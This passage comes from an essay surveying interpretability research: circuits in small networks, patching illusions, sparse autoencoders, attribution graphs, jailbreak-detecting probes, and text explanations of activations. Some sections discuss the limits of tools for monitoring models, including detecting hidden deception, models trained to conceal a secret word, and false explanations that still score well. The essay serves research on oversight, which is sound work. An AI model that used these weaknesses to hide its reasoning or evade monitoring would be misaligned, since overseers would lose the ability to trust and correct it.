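Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which here means that c is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough in practice, because with k = 1, for example, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer would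 score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. A good surrogate could fit them as well, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the part that the account leaves out was slightly harmful. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with formulas derived from their account. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing the ten directions in that layer's activations that carry the sines and cosines made the network perform worse than giving every answer the same probability.

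Nanda and colleagues also tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the adding mechanism formed between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The network's performance on new pairs barely changed during that time, so its answers did not show that the mechanism was forming. Performance improved suddenly only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

This is a real counterpart to the imaginary network that sorts numbers by swapping neighbours. A short description captures almost everything the trained network does, and interventions on its internals support the description. The network was doing something simple enough to state, as we would expect from Rudin's argument. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing exactly what it was supposed to compute. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models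 use more and larger circuits to do much harder tasks.

Later work on multiplication shows that failing to find a simple algorithm in a network doesn't prove there isn't one, because the result depends on the terms researchers use to describe the network. When they applied the frequencies used for addition to networks that multiply modulo a prime, every frequency seemed to matter, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses a version of frequency analysis suited to multiplication and finds a simple pattern again. The network converts multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

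### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

Nobody knows in advance what algorithms a language model will learn from ordinary text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple method would be to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

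The researchers looked for this method in GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), which move information between positions in the text. They worked backwards from the output, using a version of patching that alters only the route from one component to another. Their corrupted sentences kept the same wording but used three unrelated names, so there was no repeated name to discard.

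The researchers first found a few "name mover" heads, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary" and found four heads that reduce their attention to the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

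To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over the three-name sentences. In the intact model, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. With only the circuit working normally, the difference was 3.10, or 87% as large, which corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1.

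The missing 13% reflects confidence that the remaining heads contribute in ways the account doesn't describe, not the share of sentences the circuit gets wrong. The 87% doesn't measure how much of the computation the researchers understand, because they left the network's other main components, the MLP layers, running normally. When they removed every MLP layer except the first, the model could not do the task. They also couldn't explain why the four steering heads attend to the words they do.

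Because of redundancy, a component that seems unimportant when ablated alone may also be part of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one may have little effect even though removing both would be disastrous.

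Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike, whichever heads are removed. The two did behave alike when heads were removed at random or one group at a time, but a search for the worst combinations found a gap of 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the intact model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. It still did worse on the easier completeness tests, so, as with surrogates, a closer match to the output did not mean a better account of the mechanism.

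Although the circuit was an incomplete account of the model, Wang and colleagues did use it to predict correctly how the model would fail on sentences unlike those used to build the account. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

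### Larger models

Researchers have since taken circuit analysis to larger models, but mostly with less detail. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that affected the output directly, but some of them didn't attend to either name. Finding circuits by hand is slow, so others have automated the search. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues use an optimisation algorithm that removes as many connections as it can while keeping the output close to the original. They applied their method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as GPT-2 small.

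An automated search produces a list of connections, but researchers still have to work out what they do. Other researchers have studied large models with attribution graphs, which rely on a separately trained replacement for part of the network, but detailed work on circuits still often uses small models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the same name task because its answers are easy to score and there is previous research on the circuit to compare against. The findings on GPT-2 small and the adding network are still far from the account of a whole frontier system that Kästner and Crook want.

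### Interventions that wake a dormant pathway

The defence of mechanistic interpretability assumes that an account of a part is right if changing that part has the predicted effect. Makelov and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when researchers patch only one direction within an activation, meaning one combination of its numbers. Patching a single direction makes sense because a component often carries several kinds of information at once. Researchers can find a direction by having an algorithm search for one that changes the output as desired.

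Their simplest example is a network whose output always equals its input x. Its middle layer holds three values, (x, 0, x). The output ignores the first value, doubles the second and adds the third. Since the second is always zero, only the third carries the signal.

If we run the network on 5 and on 1, and patch from the first run into the second along a direction that mixes the middle layer's first two values equally, the middle layer of the second run changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch does this by using information from the first value, which the output ignores, to switch on the second, which is zero for every real input. The result is therefore misleading evidence that we have found where the network stores x.

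Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The name movers rely on information about which of the two names came first, and the researchers searched for a direction carrying that information in an MLP layer that the original study had found unimportant. Patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Part of that direction has no connection to the output, and removing that part cut the reduction to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name. The search could also find a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so it fails the same kind of sanity check that some saliency maps failed.

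A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, passed the same tests. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part that the name movers couldn't read, and 123.6% when they patched the entire stream at that point.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" for what they say are ordinary facts about networks that spread information over many neurons. They also show the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. In the three-value network, everyone agrees the third value carries the signal. But if we remove the part of that direction that has no connection to the output, as the test requires, patching from 5 into 1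 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

Wu and colleagues' other main objection concerns GPT-2 small, where the suspicious patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They would take a result that low to mean that the search had found nothing, so in their view nobody should have been misled. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer, since three such components together would change it.

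Wu and colleagues are right that the test is fallible, and Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the three-value example depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But a successful patch still doesn't show by itself that an account is correct. This limits the defence of mechanistic interpretability without defeating it, because further interventions exposed the mistake. Researchers can test a direction on new sentences, compare it with patching the entire component, and check that earlier parts of the network write to it and later parts read from it. The original study of the name circuit patched whole heads, which avoids this problem. Even so, combining activations from two inputs can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself.

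Wu and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the computation is spread more widely than the name circuit indicates. In the layer that contains two of the four steering heads, they looked for the information about which name came first. Patching any single head was not enough to make the model switch names. Patching the two steering heads together succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the full effect required patching every head in the layer. The heads identified by the original study did matter most.

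### The choice of ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name circuit in several reasonable ways. Replacing activations with values from individual sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, and removing the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads raised them. Removing connections at the specific positions named in the original account most closely matches what that account claims. With this method, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

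Most papers call this kind of score "faithfulness", but it is a form of output agreement, because it measures how closely a partly disabled network's output matches the intact network's. It is better evidence than a surrogate's score because the circuit's parts belong to the model, but it doesn't directly test what each part does.

Miller and colleagues explain some of the variation with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because a program had written its weights. For each character in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential.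 Both results are correct, because the first ablation tests whether the transformer needs input-specific information from the connection, and the second tests whether it needs any information from it. Once the researchers matched the type of ablation to the question, three automatic search methods recovered the right circuit perfectly.

The sensitivity of these scores therefore limits the defence in roughly the same way that the choice of reference case limits feature attribution. A claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it states what researchers removed and what they put in its place, but with those details it is precise enough to check.

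The variation between sentences is more troubling. Even with a fixed method, the middle half of the scores for the name circuit could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Dividing by a very small logit difference can produce the extreme scores, but it doesn't explain the wide middle range. The circuit matches the model well on average but badly on many individual sentences, so anyone using it to explain a particular output would face much the same problem as Rudin's loan applicant.

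### The difficulty of finding circuits

A researcher who has found one circuit may want to know whether a smaller circuit, or another part of the network, can produce the same behaviour. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. That is too many to test one by one, but an algorithm might be able to rule out most of them without testing each one.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of the problem have no efficient algorithm for finding an exact solution, under standard assumptions in computer science. The time needed grows so fast that an exact search becomes impractical for large networks. Accepting a nearly optimal circuit doesn't necessarily help. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi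 and van Rooij (2023) presented a proof that the task they studied can't be approximated efficiently either.

These results concern the worst case, and circuits in real networks may be easier to find. Some less demanding searches are also tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The difficulty of finding a circuit also does not count against one already found, because researchers can intervene on it and check whether their predictions hold. Nanda and colleagues recovered the adding algorithm without searching every possible set of parts.

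Hardness is a more serious limit when a claim is about the whole network. Researchers can check that a known mechanism does what they think with a manageable number of experiments, but showing that nothing else in the network could produce the same behaviour may require examining a vast number of combinations. Wang and colleagues couldn't test every subset of even their 26-head circuit, and the worst failures they found involved combinations of heads that made no obvious sense. A developer who wants to know whether a model has some way of deceiving its users needs to rule out every mechanism that could do so, and so far circuit analysis has mostly been able to confirm how known mechanisms work.

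## Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

An attention head is a real part of GPT-2 small, so researchers who patch one are working on the model itself. But heads and layers are large, and each has many unrelated functions. Individual neurons are smaller but seldom match single concepts. Researchers who want a finer account therefore often train a surrogate, a second network whose parts are easier to read, and analyse that instead.

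### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart. The concepts interfere with one another, but this does little harm if few of them are present at once.

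A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts an activation x into a long list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder converts z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The matrices W and the constants b come from training, and f sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction. Researchers call these directions features, though they are not input features such as a loan applicant's income. The entries of z give the strength of each feature in x. Training minimises the average of

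‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z).

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions cap the number of active features instead of penalising it.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone, with strength 5, gives (3, 4), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, −0.1) and a squared error of 0.02. The first two features, with strengths 3.1 and 3.9, give the activation exactly. If λ = 1, the approximate description has a loss of 0.02 + 5 = 5.02, and the exact one has a loss of 0 + 7 = 7, so training favours the approximate description.

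The network's later layers receive (3.1, 3.9), not (3, 4), and the difference may affect what they compute. The reconstruction error measures the size of the remainder, but not its effect on the output. The loss also doesn't depend on which features the network uses. If the network used the first two directions separately, but the data usually contained them in a ratio of 3 to 4, training would still favour the third feature. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a sparse autoencoder's feature can help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit of the computation.

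### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network, but not how the network computes the next one. A transcoder imitates the computation in an MLP layer, which processes each position in the text separately. It uses sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input.

For Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers trained a "cross-layer" transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

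ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a_k, summed over layers k up to ℓ,

where a_k lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k. Using these predictions in place of all the MLP outputs gives what the researchers call a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

To explain one output, the researchers run the original model on the prompt. Then they add the difference between each real MLP output and the replacement model's prediction of it back into the replacement model. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions, at their values from the original run. With these patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. If a feature for Texas has strength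 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has weight 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input.

An attribution graph maps these contributions. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the added differences and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features by reading passages that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

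The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), uses this method to examine how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin", which it could have memorised from similar sentences. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the graph indicates both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

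### What the replacement model leaves out

The unadjusted replacement model imitates the original poorly, even compared with the surrogates that Rudin criticises. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word (strictly, word fragment) matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The surrogate in Rudin's example matched its original in 90%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the replacement model, because the test excluded easy cases, in which the original gave its top prediction a probability of at least 80%. Ameisen and colleagues give no such figure for Haiku, but its transcoder had a larger reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

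Attribution graphs come from the adjusted version, which gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt. This match isn't evidence that a graph is right, because any surrogate would match perfectly if its errors were added back.

Those errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no readable meaning. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. A safety team would want to understand requests like this, but they are unlike most of the text used to train the transcoder, which makes large errors more likely.

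The graphs hold attention fixed, so they also miss some steps that depend on it. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that Haiku gave the letter next to the option marked as correct, but not how it identified that option. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes some graphs "essentially useless". Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes.

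The labels introduce further errors. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several addition features when they relied on example passages. They took one feature to represent sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Addition should be an easy case, since researchers can check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, to be worse.

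### Testing the graph on the original model

The researchers treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

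The graph correctly predicted the effects of these changes inside the original model, which is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of Texas on this prompt. The evidence for each individual node and connection in the graph is weaker, because the interventions usually changed whole groups of features, and the researchers usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their method also fixes some activations before that layer in advance, so the graph and the model can agree there automatically. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output.

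Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean the extent to which the original model uses the mechanisms in the graph. As part of their test, they compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect that removing the first feature had on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful guide to which features influence each other.

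They also made the same change to activations in the adjusted replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The effects diverged considerably more over further layers, especially in size. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test.

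One source of unfaithfulness is the cross-layer design, which shortens graphs by merging repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately on each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version puts all the Copenhagen features in the first layer, so its graph doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction does occur in the original model, the more readable graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

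Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. These graphs can reveal mechanisms that feature attribution methods such as LIME cannot.

### Autoencoders for random networks

Guided Backpropagation produced convincing saliency maps for networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. The researchers took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random weights. Some versions kept the average size and spread of the trained weights, and others used the weights from before training began. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of each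 version.

They scored the features automatically. A language model read passages that activated a feature and described it. A language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, so that the network couldn't detect repeated words.

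Text has structure before a network processes it. Most words appear in few sentences, and a random network can pass on information about which words are present. An autoencoder can then find a feature for the word "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it accurately, although the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. The feature may even accurately describe what the random network does. A high score for the language model's description therefore doesn't show that the feature is part of a learned computation.

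Other results do distinguish trained networks from random ones. The gap between them was wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar scores clearly separated trained and random one-layer transformers. In later layers, the features of trained networks also tended to respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those of random networks mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that average description scores are inadequate, but they explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

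### Random autoencoders for trained networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true directions were known. Each activation was 100 numbers long and combined about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, some of which occurred far more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations but found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active features, found 43%. It found almost all of them when every direction was equally common, so the failure isn't inevitable. But nobody has a list of the true directions for a real language model, and the reconstruction score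 wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In a normal autoencoder, the encoder learns which inputs activate each feature, and the decoder learns which direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers made one version with random, fixed encoder weights and another with random, fixed decoder directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions started random and could move during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

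The soft-frozen version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder. It explained 79% of the variation in activations, compared with 85%, and scored 0.88 for automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90. Its features corresponded to recognisable concepts such as deadlines or measurements. In another test, the researchers used only the most relevant feature to classify texts by topic, sentiment and similar properties. At one setting, the fully trained version and the version with fixed random directions both had an accuracy of 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by luck.

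Even a successful intervention on the original model may be poor evidence that an autoencoder's individual features are real. In an intervention test, researchers take the features active on "Paris", replace some of their values with those from "Tokyo", and convert the result back into an activation. A good edit makes the language model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving others alone. A fully trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher numbers of active features, and the soft-frozen version did as well or better, reaching 0.78. Before the edit, an algorithm searches for the set of features that works best, and it can assemble a useful change from features that mean little on their own. Makelov and colleagues had a similar problem when their search found an effective direction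 in a layer with random weights.

However, the soft-frozen version is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space usually have a similarity close to zero, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with fully fixed parts generally did worse. They explained only 58–60% of the variation, and the one with fixed decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. Training therefore improves an autoencoder on these measures, but by less than researchers might have assumed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

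### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

Another way to judge sparse autoencoders is to see whether they help with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing them on detecting harmful requests to a Gemma model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.

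On new datasets and jailbreaks, a linear probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier using about 20 sparse autoencoder features fitted the training data but was distinctly worse on the new requests. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of request, but thought the classifier might cope better with new ones because it used only a few meaningful features.

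They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On the new requests, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on a scale where 1 is perfect. The loss is small, but it shows that the autoencoder discards some of the information needed to recognise harmful requests.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They used 113 classification datasets and made the task harder by limiting the training examples, unbalancing the classes or corrupting the labels. Most of their comparisons simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options brought no consistent improvement. In the standard setting, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance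 fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also often did worse than a linear probe on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. Kantamneni and Engels add in a post about these results, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A feature that detects question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the flaw before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that people can also discover such flaws with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

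None of this proves that autoencoder features are unfaithful. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do worse than a linear probe at detecting it. The probe also has an advantage because somebody has already decided what it should look for and supplied labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they might reveal something that nobody thought to look for. But a linear probe that detects harmful requests doesn't have to explain how the model works, and developers can check directly how often it is right. When they only need detection, they can use a probe and avoid many of the problems with explanations.

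Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere. They still expected the method to help in some cases, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, but doubted that it or related methods such as transcoders would transform the field soon.

### Can an open model explain a closed one?

With attribution graphs, researchers can at least check the surrogate against the original model, if they have access to it. Most people outside the leading companies can't access the internals of the most capable models. They can study a model with public weights and hope that a closed model works the same way, which makes the open model an explicit surrogate. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

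Their main task used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a passage of text. They measured each model's preference between yes and no as the difference between the two answers' logits. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how this preference changed. Two models agree in their predictions if they have similar preferences across the questions, and in their reasons if they respond similarly to the same deletions. They measured both kinds of agreement with r², the share of variation in one model's values that a straight-line function of the other's can reproduce.

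Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for predictions, 0.45 for responses to deleted sentences, and 0.17 for responses to deleted single words. Models that agree on the answer often rely on different parts of the text.

The gap partly reflects how the researchers measured agreement. Two models that usually answer correctly will both favour "yes" when that is the correct answer and "no" when it isn't, which raises the correlation between their predictions. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", median agreement was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for responses to deletions. For questions whose correct answer was "no", the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement about reasons was higher than agreement about confidence. The results therefore don't show that models generally agree more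 about answers than reasons, but high agreement between predictions is still weak evidence of similar reasons.

Similar internals were also an unreliable sign that models worked in the same way. The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median r² of 0.90, but attention in one model predicted almost nothing about how another would respond to deletions, with a median r² of about 0.002.

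Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, as a surrogate to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for random choice. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Users could therefore get some indication of which predictions were wrong from how strongly one sentence supported Qwen's answer, but not from Qwen's confidence in that answer. Here, this partly answers Rudin's objection that users can't tell which of a surrogate's explanations are wrong.

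Deleting sentences can show which parts of the input matter, but not whether two models share a circuit. Chlenski and colleagues could not patch activations inside the closed models, and their tests cover only questions with a fixed set of answers. The tests also require the probabilities of the possible answers, which the companies behind the Claude and GPT-5 families do not release, so the researchers had to leave both families out.

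## Text explanations of a model's internal states

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce features that somebody still has to label and interpret. Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations directly in English. These descriptions are much easier to read than an attribution graph, but whereas a circuit consists of parts of the original model, the descriptions come from a second, opaque network that can produce fluent sentences about things that aren't in the activations. One of the main training methods also doesn't reward the descriptions for being true. Text explanations are therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks that mechanistic interpretability escapes Rudin's critique.

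### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from this text alone. Anthropic released the method in May 2026, after using it to audit new models before their release.

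If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce this error. The verbaliser tries out different texts, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that led to good reconstructions.

This procedure doesn't require the text to be readable English, and in some early runs it became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Training therefore begins with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this initial style.

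The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

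These scores mean that the text preserves enough information to remove 60–80% of the error, not that 60–80% of its sentences are true. The remaining error may also matter more to the model's behaviour than its size suggests, as with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. Each autoencoder reads only one layer, so it can miss information held elsewhere in the model.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples, a model is told to adopt a certain personality, and the oracle must answer a question about the assistant's tone from the activations alone. In others, the oracle must answer yes-or-no questions about a text or predict the words around it.

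This training does reward correct answers, but researchers can supply those answers only where they already know what the activations should contain. They have to hope the oracle's skill extends to other cases, and to some extent it does. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the oracles couldn't have got it by recovering the input.

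In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that a system could do well on earlier tests of such methods without any access to the target model's internals. A high score on those tests may therefore show only that the description contains information about the input.

Oracles also often give wrong answers, and they tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%. A question can also suggest a false answer. If researchers ask whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes this seem likely. An autoencoder receives no such question, so a mention of Russian in its output is better evidence, though still weak if the verbaliser often produces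 made-up details.

### How false text can give a good reconstruction

The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "dog" for every activation from a text about cats, and the reconstructor learned to turn "dog" into the right activation for cats, reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was false.

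An independent experiment came close to this imaginary case. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start. For the other, the researchers told Claude to make every statement about the text false. By the end of training, the second autoencoder's reconstructions were almost as good as the first's (an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70), although only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text.

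The normal autoencoder wasn't very accurate either. The share of its claims that fitted the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Zhang and Turner think a few true details may carry most of the information. Even when Claude was supposed to say only false things, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about that last word reached an FVE of 0.67.

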